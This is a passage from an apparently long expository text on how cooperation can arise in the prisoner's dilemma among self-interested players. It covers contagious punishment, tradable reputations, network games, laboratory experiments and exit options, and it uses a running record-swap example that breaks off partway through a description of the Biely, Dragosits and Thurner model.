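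Four collectors form new random pairs each month. One of them keeps the record in the first month, receives 4, and goes on keeping. In the second month the victim keeps too. With probability 2/3, the original defector meets one of the other two and receives another 4, while the victim cheats the fourth collector, and from then on nobody sends. With probability 1/3, the defector meets the victim again, the other two still know nothing, and the same odds apply the next month. Defecting is therefore worth 4 + 8δ/(3 − δ), compared with 3/(1 − δ) for always sending. Sending is at least as good if δ is about 0.44 or more. The threshold is 0.25 for two collectors and about 0.63 for twelve. Members of a larger group have to be more patient because the punishment takes longer to reach the defector.

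Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculate the incentives for twelve players with δ = 0.9. Applied to the swap, their figures imply that a collector who starts to defect will average only about 1.2 a month, well below the 3 from sending. But the threat also has to be credible, and a collector who has just suffered the first defection would rather go on sending. By keeping the next record, the collector gains 1 but will probably spread defection to one more person and so lose future parcels. With twelve collectors and δ = 0.9, this expected loss is about 1.16. Kandori's equilibrium therefore also requires a large loss from cooperating with a defector, and in the swap that loss is only 1. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, comments that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

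In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) solves the problem by making the punishment milder. At the end of each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough they all return to cooperating. Victims then have less to gain by slowing the contagion, because it may soon end anyway. Ellison sets the probability of this return so that players are just willing to cooperate while everyone else does. Each additional player who starts defecting does less damage than the one before, so players who were just willing to cooperate at first prefer to defect once the contagion has begun. For the twelve collectors with δ = 0.9, the punishment should continue each month with a probability of about 0.7. The method works for any δ above roughly 0.63, however little a player loses by being exploited. Ellison also shows that sufficiently patient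 players can cooperate without the random number.

The amnesty makes cooperation less fragile than in Kandori's version, where one mistaken defection eventually destroys it for good. Lasting differences between players are harder to deal with than mistakes. Pei notes that players may see no point in resuming cooperation after an amnesty if they believe that many others always defect. One-period maximisers do always defect, because no later punishment deters them.

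Kandori's second main result is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically.

### Experiments on observability

In the typical experiment on indirect reciprocity, anonymous subjects repeatedly decide whether to give up some money so that another subject receives a larger sum, knowing that this person will never be able to repay them. Many subjects become more than twice as likely to give if they know later partners will learn of their choice, according to Nowak and Sigmund's review. They also give more often in early rounds, when a good record has longer to pay off, which suggests they are partly investing in their reputation. But some people give even when they know nobody will find out, so investment can't be the whole explanation.

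The evidence from repeated prisoner's dilemmas is less encouraging. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, used payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 for T, R, P and S and a continuation probability of 0.9. Subjects in groups of 6 or 14 either kept the same partner throughout a repeated game or met a random member of the group in each round. With these numbers, Kandori's contagious punishment could have sustained full cooperation in the random groups, but defection quickly became the norm there. Subjects with fixed partners learned to cooperate. In the random groups, smaller group sizes and information about a partner's past actions or payoffs made little difference. When subjects who had learned to cooperate with fixed partners switched to random ones, cooperation broke down immediately.

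One reason may be the relatively large temptation to defect. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 10 and raised the partner's by 20, so c/b was 1/2, twice as high as in the swap. Duffy and Ochs also describe an earlier experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000), in which disclosing part of a player's history strongly increased cooperation at first, but cooperation declined as subjects gained experience. Information about past conduct clearly influences people, but these two experiments suggest that it doesn't reliably keep strangers cooperating, even when the game has no fixed end and in theory it could.

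### Selling a good name

In all these models, the reward for a good record comes in a later round. An owner who can sell the record may receive the reward sooner. David Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) considers sellers who each trade for only a short time, but under the name of a firm that outlives them. Customers trust the name as long as nobody has abused it. A departing owner can therefore sell it to a successor, and so has a reason not to abuse it.

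Suppose each collector trades under a shop name for one month, then sells the name and retires. Shops send parcels only to shops with a clean name, and a name stays clean unless its owner keeps a record that was due to another clean shop. At the end of the month, a clean name sells for V and a spoiled name is worth nothing. An owner who sends earns 3 + V and one who keeps earns 4, so sending is better if V is greater than 1. A newcomer earns nothing without a clean name, but with one earns 3 and can resell it. Newcomers who expect to resell at V will pay up to 3 + V, so a price above 1 is easy to sustain.

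Every owner in this chain sends, even if each is a one-period maximiser. Future trade raises the sale price an owner receives today, because buyers pay for the trade that a clean name will bring them. Premise 2 remains true of each owner, but the owner's payoffs are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma, since cooperating with a cooperator now yields 3 + V instead of 3.

Buyers have to find out about this month's conduct before they pay, or a spoiled name will sell for as much as a clean one. The owner also has to be paid within the month, because a one-period maximiser ignores money that arrives later and so keeps the record instead of selling it.

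There must also be no known last owner. Someone who cannot resell the name has no reason to protect it, so nobody will send that person a parcel, and the name is worth nothing to them. The previous owner foresees that it will not sell and so has no reason to protect it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, as it does in a series of exactly ten swaps. Steven Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset*, finds that names can keep their value even with a known end if sellers differ in quality and customers cannot see when a name changes hands. A good record is then evidence of the seller's likely quality, though imperfect evidence, because there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. The sellers in that model have a fixed quality and don't choose whether to cheat, so the result explains why a name might keep its price but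 not why its owner would behave honestly.

When a tradable name keeps its price, a one-period maximiser has a reason to cooperate even without caring about later periods. This reason depends on reputation, because the name is valuable only because other people can check its record and expect to keep trading with whoever owns it.

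## Fixed networks and the difference between imitating and maximising

The models of indirect reciprocity and contagious punishment let anyone meet anyone. In practice, people deal mostly with the same few neighbours, colleagues or trading partners. A fixed network represents this by giving each player permanent links to certain neighbours, and each player plays the prisoner's dilemma only with them. Neighbouring cooperators then receive much of the benefit of each other's cooperation. Many researchers long believed that this structure generally helped cooperation survive, even among players who cannot punish anyone or remember who did what.

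### Nowak and May's grid

That belief goes back to a model that the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. They put one player on each square of a grid and gave each a fixed action, cooperate or defect, to use against everyone. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model, describes two steps that repeat indefinitely:

1. Each player plays the game once with each of the eight surrounding players and once with themselves, and adds up the payoffs.
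2. All players compare their own total with their neighbours' totals, and each adopts the action of whoever earned the most.

With R = 1, T = 1.85, S = P = 0 and 90% cooperators at the start, clusters of cooperators and defectors expand, collide and break apart. For most starting patterns, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318. If each player were equally likely to meet any other, defection would prevail.

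To see how a cluster survives, suppose that each record collector on a grid swaps with four neighbours (above, below, left and right), and that nine senders form a three-by-three block among collectors who never send.

| Collector | Sending neighbours | Payoff now | Payoff after switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender in the centre | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Sender in the middle of a side | 3 | 8 | 12 |
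| Sender at a corner | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Keeper bordering the block | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Under Nowak and May's rule, only the "payoff now" column matters. The four keepers who border the middle of a side earn 4, see a sender earning 8, and start sending. The keepers who border a corner see nobody earning more than 4 and don't change. No sender stops, because each sees another sender who earns more than any keeper nearby. The block grows to thirteen senders and then stays as it is. But a single sender surrounded by keepers earns −4, sees neighbours earning 4, and stops at once.

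Cooperators' survival also depends on the size of the temptation, T. In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) works out the thresholds for a grid where each player plays against eight neighbours but not against itself. With R = 1, cooperators dominate if T is below 8/5, and defectors take over if T is above 5/3. Between these values, the population settles at roughly 30% cooperators.

Nowak and May's payoffs make the dilemma slightly milder than usual because S equals P, so a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, the results remain qualitatively the same if S is slightly lower than P.

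### Copying compared with best response

The last column of the table shows that copying a better-paid neighbour can lower a player's payoff. The four keepers who start sending had 4 before the switch and have 0 after it. They copied someone who earned 8, but that person had three sending neighbours and each keeper had only one. Copying a neighbour's action does not give a player the neighbour's position in the network. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, therefore call it irrational to imitate a better-paid neighbour in such networks, since this can easily lower one's payoff.

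Now suppose the collectors choose a best response to what their neighbours did in the previous round. A collector with k neighbours, m of whom send, gets 3m − (k − m) = 4m − k by sending and 4m by keeping. Keeping is worth k more, the cost of k parcels. This difference doesn't depend on m, so being in the middle of a cluster gives a collector no reason to send. The sender in the centre earns 12, more than anyone else on the grid, but could earn 16 by keeping. Sending disappears in one round if all the collectors revise their choices at once. If they revise one at a time, each sender stops on their turn and nobody starts sending.

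The same holds for any prisoner's dilemma on any fixed network, because defection gives a higher payoff on each link. Letting players treat each neighbour differently would not help cooperation either.

Copying may still reasonably describe people who don't know the payoffs or can't work out what else they could have earned. It also suits animals and microbes, where "copying" can mean that the offspring of successful individuals take over nearby sites. But cooperation among copiers doesn't show that a maximiser has a reason to cooperate.

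### Myopic players on different networks

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, tested best response in a large set of simulations. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2. This range includes the postal swap, whose payoffs become T = 4/3 and S = −1/3 when divided by 3. They placed the players on grids, random networks, small-world networks, which combine local clusters with a few long-distance links, and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many links. For comparison, they also simulated a population in which everyone plays everyone.

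In each round, each player had a 10% chance of switching to the best reply to their neighbours' last actions. If everyone had revised every round, the whole population could have alternated between cooperation and defection in some games simply because the players moved simultaneously.

When half the players cooperated at the start, the type of network made practically no difference. Running the simulations ten times longer, letting players revise one at a time, or lowering the chance of revision to 1% did not change this. In the prisoner's dilemma the outcome was defection, as follows from the calculation above. Even copying helps cooperation less in that game than Nowak and May's result suggests. Roca and colleagues report that networks have a significant effect on the prisoner's dilemma only if players copy the best-paid neighbour. If players instead compare themselves with one random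 neighbour, and are more likely to copy that neighbour when the difference in payoff is larger, the benefit is largely confined to stag hunts.

The simulations were more informative about games in which the best response depends on what the neighbours do. Suppose the collectors with four neighbours again face a fine of 2 for keeping a record after receiving one, which turns the swap into a stag hunt. If m neighbours send, sending now yields 4m − 4 and keeping yields 2m, so a collector should send if at least three neighbours send and keep if at most one does. A cluster of senders can therefore persist even though every member maximises its one-period payoff.

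In a snowdrift game, by contrast, each player does better by doing the opposite of the other. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. The swap is a snowdrift game if both collectors lose 2 when both keep their records, since S = −1 is then better than P = −2. If m neighbours send, a collector gets 4m − 4 by sending and 6m − 8 by keeping, so it should send if at most one neighbour sends and keep if at least three do. Senders and keepers can then coexist in patterns like a chessboard.

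In stag hunts, the effect of a network depended on how many players cooperated at first. When a third did, the range of payoffs that led to cooperation was about twice as large on grids as in a population where everyone plays everyone. When two thirds did, the effect reversed.

Roca and colleagues traced this to the shape of the clusters. In their example, S = −0.6 and T = 0.2 on a grid where each player has eight neighbours. A defector beside the straight edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbours and would get 0 by cooperating and 0.6 by defecting, so the edge does not advance. Where the edge has a step in it, the defector at the step has four cooperating neighbours and would get 1.6 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting. The step therefore moves along the edge, and the cluster grows.

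### A snowdrift game with a safe option

Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, gives players in a snowdrift game a third choice. Two neighbours each receive a benefit b if at least one of them does a job that costs 2 in total. If both cooperate they split the cost, and if only one does, that player pays all of it. Either can instead solve the problem alone, at a cost between 1 and 2, and receive the benefit whatever the other does. The players sit on a grid with four neighbours each and nearly always choose the best response. With b = 2.6 and a safe option that costs 1.8, their total payoffs are as follows:

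| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperate | Defect | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

A player does best by taking the safe option when no neighbour cooperates, cooperating when exactly one does, and defecting when two or more do. In Takesue's simulations all three choices persist side by side. This requires cooperation to be the best choice beside a single cooperator, which is true only if b exceeds 7/3 and the safe option costs more than 7/4. This rule of thumb fits the simulations well when b is at most 3. Above that, cooperation can also survive when the safe option costs less.

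With fewer neighbours, cooperation can survive against a less costly safe option, but it needs a higher b. With two neighbours instead of four, the safe option can cost only 3/2, but b has to exceed 3. With eight, b only has to exceed 15/7, but the safe option must cost more than 15/8. When players copy successful neighbours instead of maximising, networks widen the range of payoffs at which cooperation survives.

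A network can therefore strongly affect a one-period maximiser's choice if the best action depends on how many neighbours cooperate, but in the prisoner's dilemma defection is the best action however many do.

### Neighbours who switch together

In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026) keep the payoffs of the dilemma but change who makes the decision. The players stand in a ring, and each plays their two neighbours. Sometimes a player revises their action alone and chooses a best response, which is always to defect. At other times a player pairs with a neighbour, and the two change their actions together if neither loses and at least one gains.

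Suppose two adjacent collectors in the ring both keep their records. If both start sending, each receives one more parcel, worth 4, and sends two, losing 2 in total. Each is immediately 2 better off, whatever their other neighbours do. In general, a joint switch benefits players with k neighbours if b > kc, since each gains b from the partner but loses c for every neighbour. On a ring this means b > 2c. On a grid with four neighbours the two collectors would only break even, and with eight each would lose 4.

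On the ring, cooperation persists if b exceeds 2c and players make some of their revisions jointly, in pairs. Das Bairagya and colleagues' approximation implies that about 16% of players cooperate if one revision in ten is joint, and half cooperate if one in two is. If nobody revises jointly, everyone ends up defecting, however large b is.

These gains are immediate, so even a one-period maximiser would agree to switch jointly. But each member would do better by breaking the agreement. After the switch, a collector whose other neighbour keeps earns 3 − 1 = 2 by sending and could earn 4 by keeping. Pairs in the model cannot make a change that benefits one member at the other's expense, so each member gives up the option of keeping while the partner sends. Within the pair, one player's action therefore depends on the other's, contrary to premise 3. Players who later revise alone regain the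 option and use it, which is why cooperation never becomes universal when individual and joint revisions are mixed.

Das Bairagya and colleagues acknowledge assuming that partners commit to the joint choice and that forming a pair doesn't reduce their payoffs. This commitment produces the cooperation that seemed to come from the network. The ring matters only because it limits how many other people the two partners have to send parcels to.

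### Planning several rounds ahead

Dercole and colleagues leave each decision to the individual but allow players to look further ahead. Cooperators stop playing for a while with any neighbour who exploits them, then try again. Defectors always play and always defect. From time to time, each player works out which of the two strategies would earn more over the next h rounds, assuming the neighbours don't change theirs.

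For h = 1, defecting earns more on every network. With a horizon of two rounds or more, defecting can reduce later payoffs, because neighbours exploited in this round may refuse to play in the next. If the ratio b/c is large enough, cooperation then spreads through the whole network from any two adjacent cooperators. The required ratio falls as the horizon lengthens and tends to rise with the number of neighbours.

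For an unlimited horizon, Dercole and colleagues derive a simple condition. A player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, should cooperate if

b/c > 1 + (k/m) × x/(1 − x),

where x is the long-run probability that a cooperator gets exploited in a given round by a neighbour who always defects. If players revise their strategies once every hundred rounds on average, x is about 0.1. A player with four neighbours, only one of whom cooperates, then needs a ratio of at least about 1.4, and the postal swap's ratio is 4.

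The fixed network helps here because the same people meet again and each has only a few neighbours to keep track of. This makes it easier to reciprocate, and Dercole and colleagues find that reciprocity is necessary for cooperation. But premise 2 still has to be false, as it does under grim trigger.

### Experiments on fixed networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the idea on 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 students on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Earlier simulations had suggested that irregular networks would be particularly good at promoting cooperation. In each round, a student chose one action for all neighbours and earned 7 for mutual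 cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for meeting a defector.

Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks. It began at around 60%, soon fell to about 40%, and then declined slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds. In a second treatment of 59 rounds, students got new neighbours each round, and cooperation was close to the lower level from the start. The same students played both treatments in sequence, so experience may account for some of the difference between treatments.

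The students could see what their neighbours had earned, but these payoffs did not predict what they did next. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected responded much less to their neighbours, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated. So the students neither copied the best-paid neighbour, as players do in Nowak and May's model, nor consistently chose the best response for a single round. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), which analysed the choices of 400 players on fixed and changing grids, also notes that people cooperate much less than the models predict.

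There is also evidence that fixed networks can support cooperation. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) observed high and stable cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was greater than the number of neighbours, k. Cooperation decayed when the ratio was lower or when they reshuffled the players. This may explain part of the disagreement. Against a cooperator, a student in Aragón gave up 3 by cooperating, and a cooperating neighbour was worth 10. The ratio was about 3.3, less than the four neighbours each student had on the grid.

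However, a ratio above k doesn't give a one-period maximiser a reason to cooperate. Collectors in a ring have a ratio of 4 and only two neighbours, yet each earns 2 more by keeping both records. Reshuffling also removes the chance to reciprocate, so the experiment by Rand and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of the network from the effect of repeatedly meeting the same people.

Cooperating does not bring a player better neighbours in the same round, even though cooperators in a cluster have more cooperating neighbours. In the three-by-three block, senders have 2.7 sending neighbours on average and the keepers around them have only one each, but these figures compare different people in different positions. If the sender in the centre stops sending, they still have four sending neighbours in that round, and a keeper outside the block who starts sending still has one. The network determines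 whom they play and how many, whatever they choose, so premise 4 remains true. The neighbours' current actions, the four payoffs and the players' concern for themselves and for the coming round are also unaffected. A fixed network by itself therefore leaves all five premises in place. It could change a one-period maximiser's decision only if cooperating also gained or preserved links in the same period.

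## The option to stay out or leave

In a fixed network, players must play all their neighbours in every round. A real collector can also decline to swap. The simplest way to represent this is to add a third move to the single game.

### A third move

Suppose a record fair takes place on the Monday of the swap, and going is worth 1 to each collector. Each privately decides whether to send, keep, or stay out. If either stays out, the swap is off and both go to the fair.

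| Payoff to one player | The other sends | The other keeps | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an optional prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for staying out, O, must lie between P and R, and here it is 1. Defection is no longer dominant, because staying out yields 1 against a collector who keeps, while keeping yields 0. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium either, since each collector would gain 1 by staying out.

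But keeping still yields 1 more than sending whenever the other collector enters the swap, so a maximiser who enters will keep the record. Two maximisers who know this about each other expect 0 from entering and 1 from staying out. In every equilibrium at least one of them stays out, and both get 1. That is more than the 0 they get from mutual defection, but well below the 3 they would get if both sent.

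All five premises are still true. The original proof compared only sending and keeping, so it did not cover a third move. A collector who stays out plays fewer games, but a collector who sends still plays exactly as many as one who keeps, as premise 4 requires.

If the collectors are unsure about each other, the third move can work against cooperators. Let p be the chance that a partner who enters will send. Entering is worth 4p to a collector who intends to keep and 4p − 1 to one who intends to send, so the keeper should enter if p is above 1/4 and the sender only if p is above 1/2. *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) gives an example with higher stakes, in which T, R, P and S are 6, 2, −1 and −4 and staying out pays nothing. At p = 0.6, someone who intends to cooperate expects to lose 0.40 and should stay out, while someone who intends to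 defect expects to gain 3.20.

### Tullock's broad market

The economist Gordon Tullock was more hopeful. In "Adam Smith and the Prisoners' Dilemma", a 1985 article quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), he argued that it is better to cooperate in a broad market with many alternatives, because otherwise "you may find you have no one to noncooperate with". Myagkov and Orbell explain the reasoning in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. When people can leave an exploitative partner and look for a better one, everybody has a reason not to defect and to advertise that they cooperate.

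For this to work, people need to know before they agree to a swap whether the other person will send. They can learn this from their own earlier dealings or from gossip, but as with any reputation, the penalty for defecting would then fall in later months, which a one-period maximiser ignores. To affect the maximiser's decision, other collectors would have to recognise before this month's swap that the maximiser intends to keep rather than send.

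Suppose reliable senders agree to swap only with people they judge likely to send, and they judge correctly with probability a. Someone who intends to send then expects 3a + (1 − a), and someone who intends to keep expects 4(1 − a) + a. Intending to send is better if a is above 0.6. But seeming sincere, getting accepted and then keeping the record would be better still. A maximiser therefore has a reason to send only if others can detect that plan too.

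Myagkov and Orbell tested how well people judge each other's intentions. Students played five prisoner's dilemmas with unidentified partners, which showed how inclined they were to cooperate, and then chose partners from people sitting in full view. Their choices were worse than random, although Myagkov and Orbell had expected them to be about as good. In the first of two sets of experiments, 7% of the students who had never cooperated went unchosen, compared with 23% of the most cooperative students. In the second, the figures were 8% and 21%. Only 27 of the 234 students belonged to the most cooperative group, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results give no sign that people could spot and avoid defectors. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) describe a study in which people watched clips of a television game show based on the dilemma. On average, viewers thought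 the contestants who went on to cooperate were only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who defected.

### Withdrawing after seeing the other's choice

Collectors don't have to guess each other's intentions if each can see what the other has done before it takes effect. Suppose each hands a courier either a record or an empty box, and the courier tells each what the other handed over. Either can then cancel, in which case the courier returns everything and both go to the fair.

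A sender who learns that the other box is empty will cancel, because 1 is better than −1. Two senders will both confirm, because 3 is better than 1. Against a sender, sending therefore yields 3 and keeping yields only 1. Against a keeper, both yield 1, because a sender would cancel. Sending is never worse than keeping and sometimes better, even for a one-period maximiser. Premise 4 is now false, because whether the swap goes ahead depends on whether the collector sends, and the loss from keeping comes in the same period. Mutual keeping is still an equilibrium, since neither collector gains by switching alone, though neither loses. The arrangement also requires somebody who can undo the exchange.

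Nosenzo and Tufano compared the two kinds of exit in an experiment in which anonymous pairs of students played only once. Each student had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to a student who kept it, or 2 points to each member of the pair if contributed to a joint account. Each student earned 80 points if both contributed everything and 60 if neither contributed anything. In one treatment they had to play. In another, either student could choose before playing to give both a safe 61 points instead. In a third, either could do so after seeing what the other had contributed.

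| Treatment | Average contribution | Students contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No way out | 22% | 43% |
| Opting out before playing | 22% | 50% |
| Withdrawing afterwards | 47% | 25% |

Even in the third treatment, purely self-interested students would have contributed at most two tokens in equilibrium, because unlike the collectors, they could contribute part of what they had. If one contributes all 20 tokens and the other 11, the first still earns 62, more than the safe payoff, and the second earns 89. Each therefore has a reason to contribute a little less than the other.

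But the students who had contributed more than their partner withdrew in 80% of cases, and Nosenzo and Tufano conclude that they did so mainly to retaliate. The prospect of withdrawal seems to have made others contribute more. Still, at least one student withdrew in 76% of pairs, so most pairs ended up with the safe payoff.

### Cooperators who expect others to be like them

Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, describe how cooperators could benefit from being able to opt out even if they can't tell who else is a cooperator. People often predict what others will do from what they would do themselves. Those who intend to cooperate therefore expect cooperation and enter more games, while those who intend to defect expect defection and stay out. As a result, a larger share of the games played are between cooperators than would be expected by chance.

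Suppose half the collectors are senders, who intend to send and who agree to 90% of proposed swaps, and the other half are keepers, who intend to keep and who agree to 20%. The collectors meet at random, and if either declines the swap, both go to the fair. On average the senders earn 1.63 per meeting and the keepers 1.25. The senders lose this advantage if the keepers agree to more than about 39% of swaps. This limit is an example of the "boundary conditions" that Orbell and Dawes say their result needs. They also acknowledge that some other mechanism has to provide an "initial kick" before cooperation can evolve in this way.

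The keepers in this example do badly because they are too pessimistic. A maximiser who knew how the others behaved would agree to every swap and keep every record, earning 2.25 per meeting. Orbell and Dawes argue that it can be reasonable to treat your own choice as evidence of what others will choose. But that evidence doesn't give someone who intends to keep their record any causal reason to change their mind. Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea accept that entering and defecting still dominates entering and cooperating, and that cooperation therefore needs another explanation, such as social norms or ethical constraints.

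In *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game* (1993), Orbell and Dawes report experimental support for their model. When subjects could choose whether to play, total earnings were higher and intending cooperators did better relative to intending defectors. This was because intending cooperators were more willing to play, not because they recognised defectors.

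The 1994 article describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Subjects sat in groups of six, facing one another around a room. Each made one anonymous decision about each of the other five, without any discussion. Each had earned $20 beforehand and could lose all of it or double it. In one version, 108 subjects had to play every game. In the second, a different 108 could opt out of any game, and if either member of a pair did, neither gained or lost anything from it.

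Subjects who had to play cooperated in 42% to 52% of games, depending on their own gender and their partner's. Those who could opt out chose to play in 60% to 70% of cases, and cooperated in 52% to 59% of those cases. Cooperation was more common among those who entered, but multiplying the two rates suggests that subjects entered and cooperated in only about 31% to 40% of all cases, so the option may have kept defectors out without making anybody more cooperative.

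Nosenzo and Tufano's students also judged others by themselves. Cooperators thought 48% of the others would cooperate, and free-riders thought 31% would. However, cooperators were no more likely than free-riders to enter the game. Students who were more willing to take risks were more likely to enter. Nosenzo and Tufano suspected that the safe payoff of 61 points was too low to keep pessimists out, so they raised it to 70 in a further treatment. Only half the students then chose to play, but average contributions were again about 22%.

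*Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, 1984) offers another reason why cooperators might stay. Self-interested cooperators should be quicker than defectors to leave a group, but the cooperators in the experiments were not, and defectors may even have been more likely to leave. Orbell et al. rejected the explanation that cooperators stayed because they were more optimistic. Their evidence suggested that cooperators often stayed against their own interest, for the same ethical reasons that presumably made them cooperate. On this account, the option to leave favours cooperation because some people already care about more than their own payoff, contrary to premise 1.

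### The cost of games that never take place

An exit option can lower total payoffs even if it raises the rate of cooperation among those who play, because a cancelled game might have gone well. Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Decision-Making in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had the same people play similar games with and without an exit option. The players' combined payoff was generally lower when they could exit. The size of the effect depended on how much money was at stake, whether the players' payoffs were symmetric, and how strongly their interests conflicted.

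The rates from the 1994 experiment show how this can happen. If 45% of collectors send when they have to play, they earn 1.35 each on average. If 65% choose to enter and 55% of those send, only 42% of swaps go ahead and the average falls to 1.27, even though collectors whose swaps don't go ahead get 1 each at the fair. The option to stay out raises average earnings when mutual defection causes large losses. In one of that experiment's games, players gained $2 each if both cooperated and lost $5 each if both defected, while a defector gained $5 from a cooperator who lost $7. With the same rates of entry and cooperation, the option to stay out would reduce the average loss from about $1.60 to $0.38. This may partly explain why Orbell and Dawes found that opting out increased total earnings, while Haesevoets and colleagues generally found the opposite.

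### Leaving in repeated games

*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when successful strategies spread through a population. One motivation for the model was the economist Justin Yifu Lin's disputed theory that China's collective farms failed around 1959 partly because farmers lost the right to leave, which had discouraged free-riding.

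In the model, mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays between 1 and 2, and exiting pays a small fixed amount. Everything else pays nothing. If anyone can meet anyone and each game is played once, the only stable outcome is that everybody exits, however little exiting pays. If the game is repeated often enough, or players have reputations, cooperation can win. In a population of defectors, exiting always pays more than defecting, so the population cannot last. Once the defectors have gone, cooperating pays more than exiting, but cooperation still needs repetition or reputation to be viable.

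On a grid where players copy more successful neighbours, the exit option helps cooperators less. Defectors replace cooperators, exiters replace defectors, and cooperators replace exiters, so all three often persist. Cooperators take over completely only when the payoff for exiting is in a narrow range, for example between about 0.49 and 0.52 when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 1.4.

Players in a repeated game can also opt out for a round or two in response to others' moves. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) simulated groups of three who could do this. Cooperation reached about 94% under conditions in which compulsory repeated games and single optional games both produced little cooperation. The most successful strategies kept cooperating as long as everyone did, and responded to defection with a sequence of opting out and defecting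 before cooperating again.

The option to leave a partner for good creates a different problem, because defectors can also use it to escape punishment. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) assumes that players can leave after any round and don't know what a new partner has done before. Under these assumptions, there is no equilibrium in which everybody cooperates with every new partner from the first round. If all collectors did so, one of them could keep the first record, leave, and do the same to somebody new the next month. That collector would earn 4 every month, while the others would earn at most 3.

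The solution is for new partners to begin with a "trust-building phase" in which both defect. Suppose collectors keep their records in the first month, send from the second month on, and leave anyone who then fails to send. Let δ here be the chance that a partnership survives each month if neither chooses to leave, and let players value all months equally. Cooperators average 3δ a month. A cheat, who keeps a record in the second month too and then leaves, averages 4δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, cooperators average 2.7 and cheats about 1.9. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if δ is 1/3 or more. If δ is between 1/4 and 1/3, the partners must wait longer before sending.

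Although this phase wastes some rounds, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% in Graser and colleagues' simulations. The exact figure depends on which payoffs and survival probabilities are included, but the option did not lower cooperation in any case they tried. Cooperators leave defectors and stay with each other, so they end up together without having to recognise anyone in advance. The option to leave also makes it easier to escape universal defection. When everyone else defects and leaves immediately, two players who both stay can each take the other's staying as a sign that the other is different, and start cooperating.

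A one-period maximiser would still keep the record every month, because losing a partner affects only later payoffs.

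## A model in which maximisers choose their links

A one-period maximiser ignores the chance that partners might leave next month, but it does consider whether new partners would start swapping this month. If sending a record attracted enough new partners in time for the coming swap, sending could yield a higher payoff than keeping. Biely, Dragosits and Thurner built a model around this possibility in *Prisoner's dilemma on dynamic networks under perfect rationality*, which they circulated in 2005. They published a revised version in *Physica D* in 2007, with "co-evolving" in place of "dynamic" in the title.

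*Dynamical complex networks of rational economical agents* (Thurner, 2006) tries to explain cooperation without laws, norms or a state. The economist James Buchanan had argued in 1975 that people need a binding rule to escape the dilemma, with sanctions that change the payoffs. The paper calls this answer unsatisfactory because people usually cooperate by choice and not under force. Repetition offers another answer, but most models of it put the players on a fixed network and have them imitate one another, whereas people in a market can choose whom they deal with.

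Biely and colleagues therefore let their agents choose partners, but otherwise kept to a strict version of *homo oeconomicus*. Each agent maximises its one-period payoff, remembers only the last round, and knows only about its own partners.

### One update

Every link in the network is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the postal swap. An agent takes one action per round, so it either cooperates with all its partners or defects on all of them. In each round, each agent has a probability p_u of reconsidering its action and its links. An agent that reconsiders goes through five steps:

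1. It notes what each partner did in the last round and how much each partner earned in total.
2. It assumes that every partner will repeat that action.
3. It finds the links that would pay zero or less and plans to cut them, up to a maximum of α links. A link to a defector pays −1 to a cooperator and 0 to another defector, so the same links are unprofitable whichever action the agent takes.
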